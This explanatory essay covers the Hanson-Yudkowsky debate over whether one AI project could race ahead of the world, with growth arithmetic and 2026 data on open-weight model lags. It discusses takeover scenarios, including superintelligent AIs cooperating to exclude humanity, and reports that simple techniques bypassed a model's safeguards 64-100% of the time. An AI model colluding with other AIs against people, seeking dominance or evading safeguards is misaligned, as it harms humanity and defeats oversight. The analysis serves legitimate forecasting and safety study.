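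Hanson did not see why AIs would build on earlier wins any more than human teams of toolmakers do. One of his readers had already offered a different reason to expect inequality, which was that competitors can usually work out how a farm or factory operates, but an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server.

Secrecy of this kind protects less than it seems to, because a company can train its model on the answers of a rival's model without seeing the rival's code, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, mentions distillation and talent as ways Chinese and open-model companies might compete with the leaders. But distillation requires access to the rival's answers, so it doesn't work on a model that a company uses only for its own research, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool planned to do with its best tools.

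### Blacksmiths, countries and continents

Hanson returned to the dispute in a 2014 post, *Conflicting Abstractions*, where he described a conflict between two sets of ideas about how fast a small project could grow relative to the world. His own ideas came mostly from economics, while Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and many other futurists drew theirs largely from computing. Hanson argued that academics tend to avoid such conflicts because admitting one puts their field's reputation at risk and few people have credentials in both fields. He regretted this because a conflict can reveal that an abstraction has left out an important detail.

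A reader's comment on the post suggested that the outcome of an AI transition depends on whether AI companies resemble blacksmiths, countries or continents during industrialization. No blacksmith invented industry and used it to take over the world, so if AI companies are like blacksmiths, some will get rich. Some countries gained a considerable advantage by industrializing early, so if the companies are like countries, a few leading ones may dominate the world together. Europe more or less did invent industry and take over the world with it, so if they are like continents, there may be a foom.

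The reader wanted to know why industry had such different effects at different scales, and thought economists could model this. Hanson's reasons from 2008 may explain part of it. A blacksmith relied on other people to supply iron and coal and to buy the finished goods, and competitors could learn the same techniques. Countries also found it hard to keep secrets. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but workers left anyway and took their knowledge with them. Copying was slower between continents, and European powers used force to keep what they had gained.

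Like the blacksmith, an AI company today depends on others, since it needs customers and other firms' chips and electricity. It would become more like a continent if its AI could replace most of these suppliers. Yudkowsky had set the same condition when he explained why Engelbart failed.

Another reader doubted that the two fields conflicted. This reader thought economists could easily model a foom, and that both sides might accept the same model but disagree about its parameters. Hanson found one such disagreement after looking at Yudkowsky's 2013 report. He took Yudkowsky to believe that one project could grow much faster than others mainly because of its AI's architecture, the overall design of the mind. Hanson had not seen evidence that architecture matters so much. If it does, a single discovery could put its owner far ahead, but if ability comes from a great many details, rivals will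 already have most of them.

Hanson still held this view in 2023, when he spoke to the writer Richard Hanania for *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He called any corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", because it is far more capable than a single person and can improve itself. Cities can too, yet no firm or city has taken over the world. People already use code to improve code and warehouses, and they invest wherever improvement is cheapest. For one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, it would have to find "some much easier way of doing something really important". Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff that ends the world at less than 1%.

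Hanania suggested that a smarter being might improve faster than people do, just as people improve faster than chimpanzees. Hanson replied that intelligence already varies between companies, and that a fund that invested in the smartest ones would not beat the market. That is probably true, but all those companies employ humans, so they provide little evidence about a difference as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

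Yudkowsky, meanwhile, came to rely less on locality. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he imagined twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals and expected them to cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. If he is right, rapid sharing among AIs would prevent any one of them from taking over but would not protect people. This extends his 2008 point that humans could not use the improvements that AIs traded. It also drops part of what made the original scenario distinctive, since a group of AIs could exclude humanity even after a takeoff that was not local.

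### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead measured in months can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast capability is growing. If two projects follow the same path, with one of them a time L behind, and capability doubles in a time D, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D).

If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead is a quarter of a doubling, or a factor of 2^0.25, about 1.2. If capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead is six and a half doublings, or a factor of 2^6.5, about 90.

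| Doubling time | Factor from a three-month lead | Factor from a six-month lead | Lead that would give a factor of only 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 1 week |
| 2 weeks | 90 | 8,200 | 3.5 days |
| 1 week | 8,200 | 67 million | 2 days |

How much a head start raises a project's share of the world's AI capability depends on how fast capability doubles. Suppose a project has 1% of the total when its capability starts doubling every two weeks, and everyone else makes no progress for three months before growing at the same rate. The project's share rises to about 48% and stays there. If the doubling time is a year, the same head start raises its share only to about 1.2%.

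Hanson's own growth forecasts therefore seem to leave room for a large lead. In 2008 he projected an economy that doubled every week to month, which would put a project with a three-month lead ahead by a factor of between 8 and 8,200. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his 2023 forecast of an economy that doubles "every few months or faster", and even at that rate a three-month lead might amount to a factor of two.

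He would answer that the lead would not last three months. In 2008 he considered the possibility that a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If followers need a quarter of a doubling time to catch up, their lag will shrink to 3.5 days when capability doubles every two weeks, and the leader will still be ahead by a factor of only 1.2.

Whether the lag would shrink like this depends on what causes it. Followers have to learn what the leader did, test it, train a model and find enough computing power. AI could speed up much of this work, but a follower's AI may not be as good as the leader's, and the follower may have to wait for chips when the leader already has them.

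Short lags between projects in the past cannot settle whether the gains would spread, because in the few months a rival took to copy the leader, the leader advanced by only a fraction of a doubling. If progress were much faster, the same lag would leave the rival much further behind.

### How close the followers were in 2026

Several companies were near the front in late 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In May Epoch AI had equated a gap of eight points with about four months, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

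Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed some months later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

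The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Among earlier open models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

The lag also depends on the kind of test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, found that the previous version, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

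*How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests and finds that open models lag by about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure general ability better. Many published estimates may therefore understate the lag.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons to convert the lag between open and closed models into a difference in capability. It estimates that open models were about 4.4 months behind, and that the time horizons of closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If time horizons doubled every two weeks, the same lag would give a ratio of about 760.

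Mozilla estimated that the time horizons of open models were doubling faster than those of the leading models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But open models may be improving faster only because copying is easier than leading, in which case their progress should slow as they get closer to the leading models.

Computing power is more concentrated than these scores suggest. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A follower can learn an algorithm in a day but may need years to build the data centres to use it on the same scale. This favours a small group of American companies, but no single company within that group.

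If Hanson's supposition is right, lags should shrink as progress speeds up. The evidence so far is mixed. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress became almost twice as fast over roughly the same period. If the lag had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen to about a month and a half.

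On the other hand, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap is narrowing in cybersecurity. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lagged the frontier by six to ten months through most of 2025, and that more recent ones lag by four to seven months. These estimates use different tests and only a few models, so a change of a month or two could easily be noise.

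### Models held back from release

All these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model in its own research for two months before releasing it, an open model that seems three months behind is really five. The date of first internal use matters more for locality, because a company can use an unreleased model to improve the next one.

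Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much protection withholding a model can give. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to trusted organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same ability eventually.

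About five months later, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and anyone could download it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Restricting access had not stopped the ability from spreading, much as Hanson would have expected, but it gave defenders a head start of about five months. If capability had been doubling every two weeks, a five-month lead would have meant nearly 1,900 times as much capability.
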